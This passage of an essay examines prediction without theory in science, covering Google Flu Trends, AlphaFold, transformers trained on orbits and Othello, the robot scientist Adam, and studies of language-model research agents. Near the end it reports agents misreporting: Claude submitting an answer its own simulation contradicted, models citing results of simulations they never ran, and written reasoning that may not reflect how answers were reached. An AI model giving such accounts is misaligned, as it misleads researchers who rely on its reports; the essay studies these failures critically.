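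These repairs are a success for prediction without theory. ARGO has no account of why people search for "pnumonia", but it soon adjusts when the word stops being useful. It can do so only because thousands of doctors' practices and hospitals keep reporting what the searches are supposed to predict. Alignment researchers often have no comparable data. If developers learned each week how often their model had lied, they could recalibrate a faulty lie detector in the same way, but they would have little need for the detector because they would already have most of the information it was meant to provide.

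### Whether any analysis is free of theory

Norvig argues that people always use data together with some theory. If a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000 flips, you might predict a 51.3% chance of heads next time. That prediction assumes the future will resemble the past and the price of gold doesn't affect the coin. Theory can also determine which data scientists keep. In *What Good is a Theory?*, Carroll (2008) cites an estimate that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would produce 10 petabytes of data a second but store only 15 petabytes a year. Physicists therefore had to decide in advance which collisions were worth keeping.

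Breiman's own work is another example. He built a decision tree that detected chlorine in chemical compounds with 95% accuracy from measurements of their fragments. He first researched the signs that chlorine leaves in such measurements, then used them to write 1,500 yes-or-no questions as candidates for the tree. An earlier project applied statistical methods to more than 450 weather variables to predict smog in Los Angeles, and it failed because it raised too many false alarms.

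Philosophers have studied where theory enters data-driven research. In *Data-Centric Biology* (2016), Sabina Leonelli follows biological data from the laboratories that produce them to the databases where others find them. Curators have to label each item, for example with a gene and the process it takes part in, and the labels reflect what biologists currently believe about genes and processes. The CDC's flu data also depended on a medical judgement about what flu looks like. The CDC counted patients as having flu-like illness if they had a temperature above 100°F with a cough or sore throat, a definition that also includes other infections.

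Mel Andrews argues in *The Devil in the Data* (2023) that machine learning is no more theory-free than older statistics. In later work with Andrew Smart and Abeba Birhane, Andrews warns that believing it is theory-free makes bad theories harder to notice. For example, a program meant to detect criminals from photographs of faces relies on the assumption that criminality shows in the face, even if its mathematics is neutral.

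Wolfgang Pietsch argues in *Aspects of Theory-Ladenness in Data-Intensive Science* (2015) that researchers need theory to frame a problem and choose the variables, but may not need any hypothesis about how those variables are related. Google's engineers, for example, chose to compare searches with doctors' visits because sick people look up their symptoms, but they left everything else to the program.

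This seems the best way to settle the dispute. Anderson's slogan is false if "theory" includes every assumption behind a dataset, but a defender can reply that such assumptions don't amount to a theory of influenza, and that Google predicted flu for a while without one. The critics have a stronger argument when they say that hidden assumptions are more dangerous than stated ones. Norvig retells a story about the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who found a student wiring a neural network at random so that it would have no preconceptions about how to play tic-tac-toe. Minsky shut his eyes, explaining that this would make the room empty. The network still had preconceptions, but the student didn't know what they were.

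### AlphaFold

Flu Trends is easy to criticise, so a fair assessment of Anderson's idea should also consider its best example, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and biologists tried for decades to predict the shape from the sequence. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 largely solved this problem for single proteins. It did so in a contest that is a severe test because it uses structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

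AlphaFold contains plenty of theory in Pietsch's first sense. It learned from structures that experimenters collected over half a century. It also compares versions of a protein from many species, because amino acids that touch tend to evolve together, and its design reflects the geometry of three-dimensional space. But nobody built a theory of how a protein folds into it, and its output doesn't include one.

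AlphaFold may still have learned some of the physics. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov (2022) gave it candidate structures of varying quality, without the evolutionary comparisons, and found that its confidence scores were a very good guide to which structures were accurate. They concluded that it had learned an approximate energy function, which measures how stable a shape is.

Later tests were less encouraging. Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues (2024) studied proteins that switch between two shapes. Versions of AlphaFold predicted the switch for 35% of the proteins that were probably in their training data, but for only one of seven that were not. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores also failed to distinguish stable shapes from unstable ones. Matthew Masters and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, which also predict how proteins bind to small molecules. On a computer,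 they replaced the amino acids that hold the molecule ATP in a protein's pocket. In one version, they used bulky amino acids that left no room for ATP. The models mostly still placed ATP in the pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms. The expected result was based on chemistry rather than a laboratory measurement, but overlapping atoms are wrong regardless.

So AlphaFold does extremely well on natural proteins and much less well when someone alters them. It has lasted better than Flu Trends because the physics of folding doesn't change from year to year. Most proteins also have many evolutionary relatives, so Norvig's condition usually holds. It may not hold for a drug designer who wants to know what an altered pocket will do, and AlphaFold's record on natural proteins can't show whether it does.

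### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that useful predictions could also make scientists worse at noticing what they don't understand. They describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand something more deeply than they do because an AI tool predicts it. They may think they are exploring all the hypotheses worth testing when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. They may also think the tool is objective, although it reflects the viewpoints in its data and those of its designers.

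The evidence for the first is mostly indirect. In earlier experiments, people overrated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips until they had to explain them, and they thought they understood a phenomenon better when told that scientists understood it. Messeri and Crockett extend these findings to scientists who use AI, but do not test whether they hold there. The evidence on the second is more direct. Qianyue Hao and colleagues studied tens of millions of papers and found that researchers who use AI publish more and attract more citations, but collectively study a range of topics about 5% narrower. AI may not be the cause, since subjects with plenty of data attract both AI and researchers.

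One reply is that people and machines can divide the work. In *The Denario project*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) present an AI research assistant that can take a project from an idea to a draft paper. They suggest that such systems explore many possibilities superficially while researchers study the most promising ones in depth. This could widen the range of topics instead of narrowing it, if the system's list of possibilities is varied.

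Two philosophers had already argued that a model's opacity need not prevent understanding. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), holds that the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models. Dermatologists know why a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding even if they can't follow its calculations. By this standard, "pnumonia" was a problem because nobody had checked what connected it to flu.

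Eamon Duede, in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), points out that scientists can use a network just to get an idea and then establish it by other means. Mathematicians did this when a network showed that two apparently unrelated properties of knots could predict each other. They worked out which features the network was relying on, guessed a formula, found counterexamples to it, and proved a corrected version. Duede's defence works whenever somebody goes on to establish the idea independently. Messeri and Crockett worry that a scientist who already feels she understands the result won't do that further work.

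## A network that predicts orbits without the law of gravity

Whether AlphaFold learned the physics of folding is hard to tell, because nobody has a complete theory to compare it with. Planetary orbits are easier to study, since physicists have known Newton's law of gravity for more than three centuries. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits and checked whether it had learned that law. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. But when they trained it further to predict forces, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law or any other sensible one.

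### Good orbits and bad forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and turned each into a list of positions at regular intervals. Their network was a transformer, the type behind today's language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers. It learned to predict the next position in a list from the earlier ones, as a language model predicts the next word. The lists contained 20 billion tokens in total, the units the network reads.

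On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (An R² of 1 means no error, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.) High scores are easy to get on this task because planets don't move far between observations. Judging by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report, repeating a planet's last position would score about 0.998. But the network also predicted well 100 steps ahead, with a mean squared error about a thousand times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

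According to Newton, the force between a planet and its star is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it a little further on a new task. They gave it the correct forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. Then they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, including these:

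- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues tried a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples, so the formula search itself was working.

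Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This seems too strong, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one set of test systems, and a single network computes a single function. More likely, its predictions followed no simple formula, and the search fitted different accidental patterns in each sample. Either way, the network failed to learn Newton's law.

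The task may also have been unfair. Around a much heavier star, light and heavy planets follow almost the same path, so a planet's own mass, which the force depends on, is hard to infer from its positions. To address this, Vafa and colleagues revealed the force at two points on each test orbit, which is enough to work out the product of the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which visibly move. The formula they got from that network was F ∝ m₁/eʳ. This force does weaken with distance, but going from 10 to 20 units away would weaken it by a factor of about 22,000, compared with 4 under Newton's law.

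### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test. A learning system's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to extend to new cases when its data leave several possible. If a network has learned Newton's mechanics, it should extend a few examples in ways that depend on masses, positions and velocities, whatever the new task is. The inductive bias probe checks this in four steps:

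1. Choose a theory, and list the states that matter according to it.
2. Make many small datasets in which the right answer depends only on the state, but in a different random way each time.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' predictions for new inputs in the same state and in different states.

Suppose the network reads lists of moves by a walker who starts at position 1 on a line. "Right" and "right, left, right" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune a copy of the network on some labelled lists, and record its predictions for these three lists. They do this four times, with new labels each time.

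| Dataset | Right | Right, left, right | Right, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Respecting states* means giving the same prediction for inputs in the same state. The first two lists end in the same place, and their predictions match in three of four datasets, for a score of 0.75. A perfect network would score 1.

*Distinguishing states* means giving different predictions for inputs in different states. The predictions for "right" and "right, right" differ in two datasets, and those for "right, left, right" and "right, right" differ in one, so three of the eight comparisons differ, a score of 0.375. A perfect network would score about 0.5 here, because random labels give two positions the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, which would turn the two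 scores here into 0.5 and 0.75.

A network needs to do well on both. A network that always predicted 1 would respect states perfectly but never distinguish them, and one that guessed randomly would do the opposite.

When Vafa and colleagues ran a real version with five positions, their transformer always predicted a legal next move but scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. For orbits, where states vary continuously, they measured how close the predictions were instead of counting matches. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the network on 100 small datasets and compared them with a model that received the true state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

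### Enough of the board

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from 20 million games, without showing them the board. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, which seems to require keeping track of the board.

But with the board as the state, its probe scores were only 0.70 for respecting states and 0.62 for distinguishing them. A copy that hadn't trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello seems to have made the transformer worse at telling boards apart.

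The likely reason is that different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and the training task only rewards getting the moves right. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned another type of network, Mamba, to reconstruct the board. It often got some discs wrong, but the board it produced often still had exactly the right legal moves.

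Other studies are more favourable. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work that read the board from a similar network's internal activity and changed its predicted moves by altering that activity. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. Even Vafa and colleagues found that training on games helped the transformer learn to identify which colour had more discs. After fine-tuning, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained copy.

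These results are compatible because the network can hold plenty of information about the board and still group boards by their legal moves when it has only a few examples of a new task. The probe scores therefore don't show that it learned nothing about the board.

### Did fine-tuning damage the network?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and attributed the inaccurate forces to the fine-tuning. They left the trained network unchanged and looked for a weighted sum of its internal activity that matched the true force. On orbits outside the training conditions, this readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the force. The same kind of readout from the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's computation accounted for much of the match. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. For Jupiter it was about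 −0.9, as if the sun were pushing the planet away.

They attribute this to fine-tuning data that were too narrow. Every orbit in our solar system is around the same star, and training on those orbits erased some of the network's information about speed and distance. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original network predicted badly and the readout found almost nothing, but after fine-tuning, the network's answers had a correlation of 0.71 with the truth.

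This criticism is serious for the solar system result but less convincing for the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues got those after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses. Internò and colleagues didn't cleanly recover Newton's law either. Their best formula combined 0.1/r² with a leftover sine term, and neither of their two simpler formulas contained 1/r². One of the simpler formulas, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes gravity stronger as the planet moves away.

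The two teams also asked different questions. Internò and colleagues tested whether the force could be recovered from the network with 10,000 labelled examples, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network would apply Newton's mechanics when it learned a new task. A developer who plans to train a model further needs to answer the second question, even if the answer to the first is reassuring.

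In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) also got poor force predictions from a transformer of about the same size. They fine-tuned it on 25 forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction and 0 for a right angle. The average cosine was 0.337, equivalent to a constant error of about 70 degrees. It rose to 0.544 when they used positions relative to the star and trained the network to predict how its internal activity would change as the planet moved.

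Learning more physics didn't always improve the forecasts, though. When Christou and colleagues gave a network that also compared pairs of bodies the same extra training, its forecasts conserved angular momentum better, but the error in the predicted positions more than doubled.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer hadn't learned the force, and found three changes that made a difference. They began with how the original network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. Before training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any other two, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

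The first change was to use continuous coordinates, so that nearby positions have nearly equal numbers. But with continuous coordinates, small errors built up as the network predicted further ahead, and its predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted better than networks that used bins.

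The third change was to shorten the context window, the number of past positions the network can use, from 100 to two. In Newton's mechanics, two positions are enough if the time step is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Without any force, the planet would repeat its last step in a straight line. The difference between its next step and its last comes from the acceleration, which points towards the star.

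To find out what the networks had learned, Liu and colleagues looked for weighted sums of internal activity that matched either the force or the orbit's shape. They reported the best match from any layer.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for shape of ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long window, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, as Kepler might have done, but with a short window it seems to calculate a force, as Newton would have.

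The network with the long window also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to 100 noisy points is more reliable than a force estimated from two. A team choosing by prediction error would therefore have picked the network that fits ellipses over the one that estimates a force. Liu and colleagues chose the window of two because they already knew the form of Newton's equation.

Their result has other limits. A network given only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to the acceleration to predict accurately, so finding the force inside it isn't very surprising. Every star in their data also had the same mass. The short window wouldn't have worked on the original data, where the stars' masses varied tenfold, because two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not how strongly its star pulls.

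Liu and colleagues describe the ellipse-fitting network as a mere curve-fitter, which somewhat understates what Kepler achieved. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that Kepler's ellipses gave him more understanding than a smooth curve drawn through a planet's recorded positions in the sky would have, because he could derive those positions from a compact geometric model. But his model holds under fewer interventions than Newton's. If a passing star knocked a planet off course, the old ellipse would no longer fit, while the law of gravity would still give the new orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that the short-window network would have the same advantage in unfamiliar conditions.

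### Building in the laws of motion

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had already recovered the law of gravity from a network by giving it much more help. They used 30 years of NASA data on the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. For each pair of bodies, the network calculated an interaction from their separation. It then added up the interactions on each body and divided the total by an adjustable number to get the body's acceleration.

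That number plays the role of mass, because the division follows Newton's second law, force = mass × acceleration. Lemos and colleagues also built in his third law by making the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. During training, they rotated the whole system at random so that the network would not favor any direction. The network only had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance.

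Symbolic regression then tested more than 100 million formulas against the learned interaction, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravity. The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. The estimated masses were off by 9.1% on average at first, and by 1.6% after Lemos and colleagues replaced the learned interaction with the formula and refitted the masses.

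The data also helped the network. NASA's tables come from fitting a gravitational model to observations, so they already reflected the law of gravity. The network still had to find the form of the force, so the result has some value, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work on raw observations of something nobody understands.

Lemos and colleagues state their assumptions openly and argue that nobody can discover a theory without making some. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, tried to assume less. They gave their program simulated experiments but not the concepts of mass, energy or force, and it built its own versions of these before finding the law of gravity. But people designed the rules it uses to propose new concepts and decide which to keep.

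These experiments suggest that the right assumptions matter more than the amount of data, since the network trained on one solar system yielded the law and the transformer trained on 10 million didn't. But it is hard to know which assumptions are right before anyone knows the law.

### When nobody knows the law

Scientists who use such networks on real problems usually don't have a known law to check them against. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* warns that a transformer trained on recordings from the brain's motor cortex might predict held-out activity very well without telling anyone what the circuit computes. The inductive bias probe can't settle such a case by itself because someone has to specify the states first, a limitation Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. In orbital mechanics the states are masses, positions and velocities, but nobody has a comparable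 list for honesty or for a language model's goals.

The probe could still help researchers compare guesses. In the lie detector example, a team might suspect that its model groups requests by whether they contain the word "pretend" instead of by whether the answer is a lie. The team could run the probe once with each grouping as the states and see which grouping the model's predictions follow more closely. Vafa and colleagues made a similar comparison in Othello, between whole boards and sets of legal moves.

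But the team thought of legal moves because they understood the game and what the training rewarded. If the model relied on something nobody had suspected, it could score badly on every grouping they tried, and they would learn only that their guesses were wrong.

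## Laboratory agents, from the robot scientist Adam to language models

Without a known law to check against, scientists have to guess at an explanation, work out what it implies and test those implications by experiment. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues at Aberystwyth University reported that a robot called Adam had gone through this whole cycle to find out what certain yeast genes do. Language-model agents now attempt the same cycle in many fields, but it is much harder to check how they reach their conclusions.

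### Finding missing genes in yeast

Biologists knew of many chemical reactions in yeast cells, and of the enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions) that carry them out, without knowing which genes encode those enzymes. Adam looked for the genes. It began with a model of yeast metabolism, written as logical statements, that covered about 1,200 genes and 800 chemical compounds. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe how it got from the model to a hypothesis:

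1. Find an enzyme in the model that has no known yeast gene.
2. Look up the genes for that enzyme in other organisms.
3. Search the yeast genome for genes with similar sequences.
4. Propose that each close match encodes the enzyme.

Adam then deduced testable predictions from the model. One of the enzymes helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. If a particular gene encodes that enzyme, a strain without the gene should have trouble making lysine, and adding certain nutrients should affect its growth more than that of normal yeast. So Adam grew both strains with and without each nutrient and compared the differences. Robot arms fetched the strains from a freezer and mixed their food, and a plate reader tracked growth by measuring how cloudy each culture became. Adam could start about a thousand experiments a day, each lasting several days.

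In earlier work on another group of amino acids, the software chose experiments to minimise the total cost of finding all the genes, according to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*. The choice matters because some experiments rule out many more hypotheses than others. Suppose a strain can't grow because it lacks one of eight enzymes that act one after another. If you feed it the compound that cells normally make halfway along the chain, whether it grows shows whether the missing enzyme comes before or after that point. Three such experiments always find the enzyme, while checking the enzymes one at a time would take 4.4 on average.

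Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. It counted a hypothesis as supported if fewer than 5% of random relabellings of the cultures would separate the two strains as well as the true labels did. The results in *The Automation of Science* (2009) were as follows.

| Adam's result | What else biologists knew | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | No earlier evidence | 12 |
| Supported | Already established | 5 |
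| Supported | Another explanation is available | 1 |
| Not supported | Already established | 1 |
| Not supported | No earlier evidence | 1 |

Adam proposed the six established hypotheses only because its database was incomplete. They are therefore a useful check on its methods, and its experiments supported five of them.

For each gene, Adam tried up to 11 nutrients and reported the one that separated the strains best, which makes it more likely that some of the twelve new findings are due to chance. But even if you multiply each probability by the number of nutrients, ten of the twelve stay below 5%. One of the other two findings concerned the lysine enzyme, which King's team tested more directly. They purified the proteins from three genes that Adam had linked to this enzyme and found that all three carry out the reaction. This overlap may explain why biologists had missed some of these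 genes, since a strain that loses one still has the others.

### What people supplied and what they could inspect

People did much of the work before Adam started. According to the University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO*, Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir helped build the metabolic model and designed the growth conditions. Adam's team also corrected the model by hand where it conflicted with other sources, and decided in advance that every hypothesis would have the form "this gene encodes this enzyme". Adam could choose the gene and the enzyme but could not propose any other kind of hypothesis. King and colleagues accepted that the resulting knowledge was modest, though they thought it might settle a 50-year-old puzzle about the lysine enzyme.

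Because people had supplied so much in explicit form, they could inspect every step. For example, they could trace Adam's reason for giving a strain a particular nutrient back to a reaction in the model, a gene in another organism and a similarity score. The software linked 6.6 million measurements to more than 10,000 units of research, arranged in a tree ten levels deep. Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* includes a separate logic file for each of the 20 genes. Human scientists rarely keep such records, but *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* describes them as a natural by-product of how robot scientists work.

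The doubtful result in the table shows how far this kind of record can support a conclusion. Adam concluded that a gene called YIL033C encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. The evidence looked excellent, because Adam tested 11 nutrients and told the strains apart with 92% accuracy, the second highest of all 20. But YIL033C also encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, and losing that part could have changed the strain's growth whether or not the gene has anything to do with glutaminase. Deleting the gene therefore could not isolate the effect of losing glutaminase.

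Adam couldn't have considered this explanation, because its model didn't represent that kind of regulation. (The gene may do both jobs, and Sparkes and colleagues mention some evidence that it does.) People noticed the problem by comparing Adam's conclusions with the scientific literature, not from the record alone. Once they suspected it, they could confirm from the model that the regulation was missing.

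### Labelling the steps of language-model agents

A language model is trained on far more biology than Adam's programmers wrote down, and might well be able to describe what else YIL033C does. But nobody can inspect a list of its assumptions. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how such models do science by studying the text the models generate as they work.

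They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating a melting crystal. Others required it to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a solution. For that task, the agent had a limited amount of the sample and could run tests such as adding reagents or checking the colour of a flame. A program calculated what would happen from real thermodynamic data. The agents did very well on the easier procedures, but even the best scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the ion task and of a task that required identifying molecules from their spectra.

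To study how the agents reasoned, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in 626 traces, the written records of single runs. The labels would apply to an invented run of the ion task like this:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The white solid is lead chloride. |
| Test | Add ammonia. |
| Evidence | The solid dissolves. |
| Judgement | Lead chloride wouldn't dissolve in ammonia. |
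| Update | It is probably silver chloride instead. |
| Commitment | Treat silver as the answer and stop revising it. |

Claude then drew links between the steps, for example from a hypothesis to its test, and had to support each label and link with a quotation from the trace. Each trace became a diagram that a program could search for patterns. An untested claim is a hypothesis with no link to any test, and ignored evidence is a result with no link to any later judgement or hypothesis. The table shows the share of traces in which each pattern appeared at least once.

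| Pattern | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revision after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | – | 23% | 24% | 8% |

(The figures for single models are averages across domains, so they don't average exactly to the overall figures. The paper's appendix also gives revision rates of 4% and 1% for Claude and GPT-4o in its opening text, which conflict with its own detailed results.)

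One trace shows how bad the reasoning could be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and proposed an isopropyl ester. It simulated the ester's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. Claude wrote that the molecule wasn't an isopropyl ester, but submitted that answer anyway on the grounds that simulations are only approximate.

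### How much the percentages show

The most quoted figure, that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces, is the least informative. It measures how many traces contain at least one ignored result, not how much of the evidence agents ignored. Suppose an agent gets 20 results in a run and has a 95% chance of using each one. The chance that it leaves at least one unused is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An agent that runs more tests has more chances to ignore a result. This may be why Claude, which used its tools the most and performed best, did worst on this measure.

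Every tool output also counted as evidence, even a routine list of files. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of traces on the procedural tasks, where they were most successful, and in 60% on the tasks that required them to test hypotheses. So ignoring evidence is a poor predictor of whether a run will fail.

The labelling probably raised the count of ignored evidence, because Ríos-García and colleagues told Claude to leave out any link it was unsure of, and an omitted link can make evidence look ignored. Experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels and links, but they seem to have checked the ones it assigned rather than looked for ones it had missed.

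The low rate of revision is also hard to interpret, since an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The unresolved contradictions are better evidence of bad reasoning. In almost a quarter of the traces from Claude and GPT-4o, something contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither changed the hypothesis nor proposed another. The agents also rarely ran several independent tests, which is a weakness because it often takes a second kind of test to expose a mistake like Adam's. But nobody labelled the notes of human chemists working on the same problems, so it is unclear how much worse the agents were than people.

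Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that better scaffolds won't fix these problems. A scaffold is the software around a language model that passes its requests to tools and returns the results. In their statistical model of which runs succeed, the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance, while the language model's reasoning ability, measured by separate test questions, accounted for 41.4%. But they compared only two simple scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the model formatted its requests. Neither required the agent to keep track of its hypotheses, so we can't infer from the 1.5% how well an agent would do with a scaffold that had this requirement.

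### Whether the process has to justify the result

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude more broadly that the knowledge these agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". Taken literally, this still allows the knowledge to be justified by independent confirmation, which Duede relies on in his defence of opaque networks. A chemist can make the molecule that an agent proposes and measure its spectrum, just as King's team purified the yeast proteins. The process matters most when nobody can make such an independent check, which is often the case for claims about how a future AI system will behave.

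A process can also be trustworthy because it has worked well before, even if it doesn't look like textbook science. These agents have scored well on procedures and poorly on hidden structures. Those poor scores, rather than the diagrams of the agents' reasoning, are a strong reason to distrust the agents on problems that involve hidden structures.

A deeper difficulty is that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The paper's introduction describes the real process as "largely inaccessible to scrutiny". A model might use a result without mentioning it, and the diagram would then wrongly show that evidence as ignored. It might also settle on an answer first and then write a story of conjecture and refutation, which would look excellent in the diagram. Adam didn't have this problem because its logical steps were the process that produced its conclusions. The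 ester case is more convincing than a missing link because Claude explicitly stated the contradiction and then submitted the answer it had ruled out.

Ríos-García and colleagues intervened in the process by starting agents partway through an earlier run, which gives better evidence than reading about the process. On the ion and spectrum tasks, a successful run helped agents only when they inherited nearly all of it. Agents that inherited most of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time on these tasks, but at least 40% of the time on a task that involved predicting the properties of materials. Ríos-García and colleagues infer that agents get stuck on earlier mistakes. That is plausible, but in the ion task a failed run had also used up some of the limited sample, so the agents may have had less to work with.

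The models are also old, with GPT-4o dating from 2024 and the other two from 2025. The paper argues that stronger models know more but reason in much the same way. In its results, though, Claude revised hypotheses after refutation about twice as often as GPT-4o and was much more likely to test one hypothesis in several ways. But Claude left contradictions unresolved just as often as GPT-4o, so it's hard to predict from these three models how current ones would do.

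### Updating beliefs correctly

More recent evidence concerns one part of scientific reasoning, which is how far a result should change your mind. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Multiply the initial probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the result if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the products so that they add up to one. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that a gene encodes a certain enzyme. A growth test comes out positive 80% of the time if it does and 20% of the time if it doesn't. After a positive result, the probability is

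0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether language models can do this over a series of experiments. They invented worlds that had eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and used made-up names so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Each model received the initial probabilities and a full description of how likely each result was for each class. It then chose experiments and updated its probabilities after each one.

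When models had to answer without reasoning first, the probability they gave to the correct class ended up more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. When they could reason at length, modern models calculated the probabilities almost exactly, and one, Gemma-4-31B, identified the proteins as well as the ideal reasoner did.

In a harder version, no formula gives the probabilities and the only practical method is to simulate many random cases. Without code execution, models correctly identified the need for a simulation but then reported results from ones they had never run. With access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

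This is real progress, and it weakens the idea that language models can't handle evidence properly. But Filbry and colleagues asked for probabilities and supplied a complete list of hypotheses, whereas Ríos-García and colleagues watched what agents did when they weren't asked for any. If the list is incomplete, correct arithmetic can still give the wrong probability. In the gene example, suppose the agent has overlooked that 20 of the 70 percentage points against its hypothesis belong to the possibility that the gene affects growth in some other way, and would also pass the test 80% of the time. The correct answer is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.16 + 0.10), or 48%, but the agent calculates 63%. Adam's conclusion about YIL033C was wrong for the same reason.

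Filbry and colleagues also found that models often contradict themselves between conversations. For example, a model might give a film a higher chance of scoring at least 95% with critics than of scoring at least 90%. For almost every combination of model and basic probability rule, the model broke the rule in more than half of cases when the questions came in separate conversations. When the questions came in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of cases and Gemma in one case out of 30. A long research project may involve many conversations, so Filbry and colleagues recommend that agents keep an explicit record of their beliefs.

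### Making agents record their hypotheses

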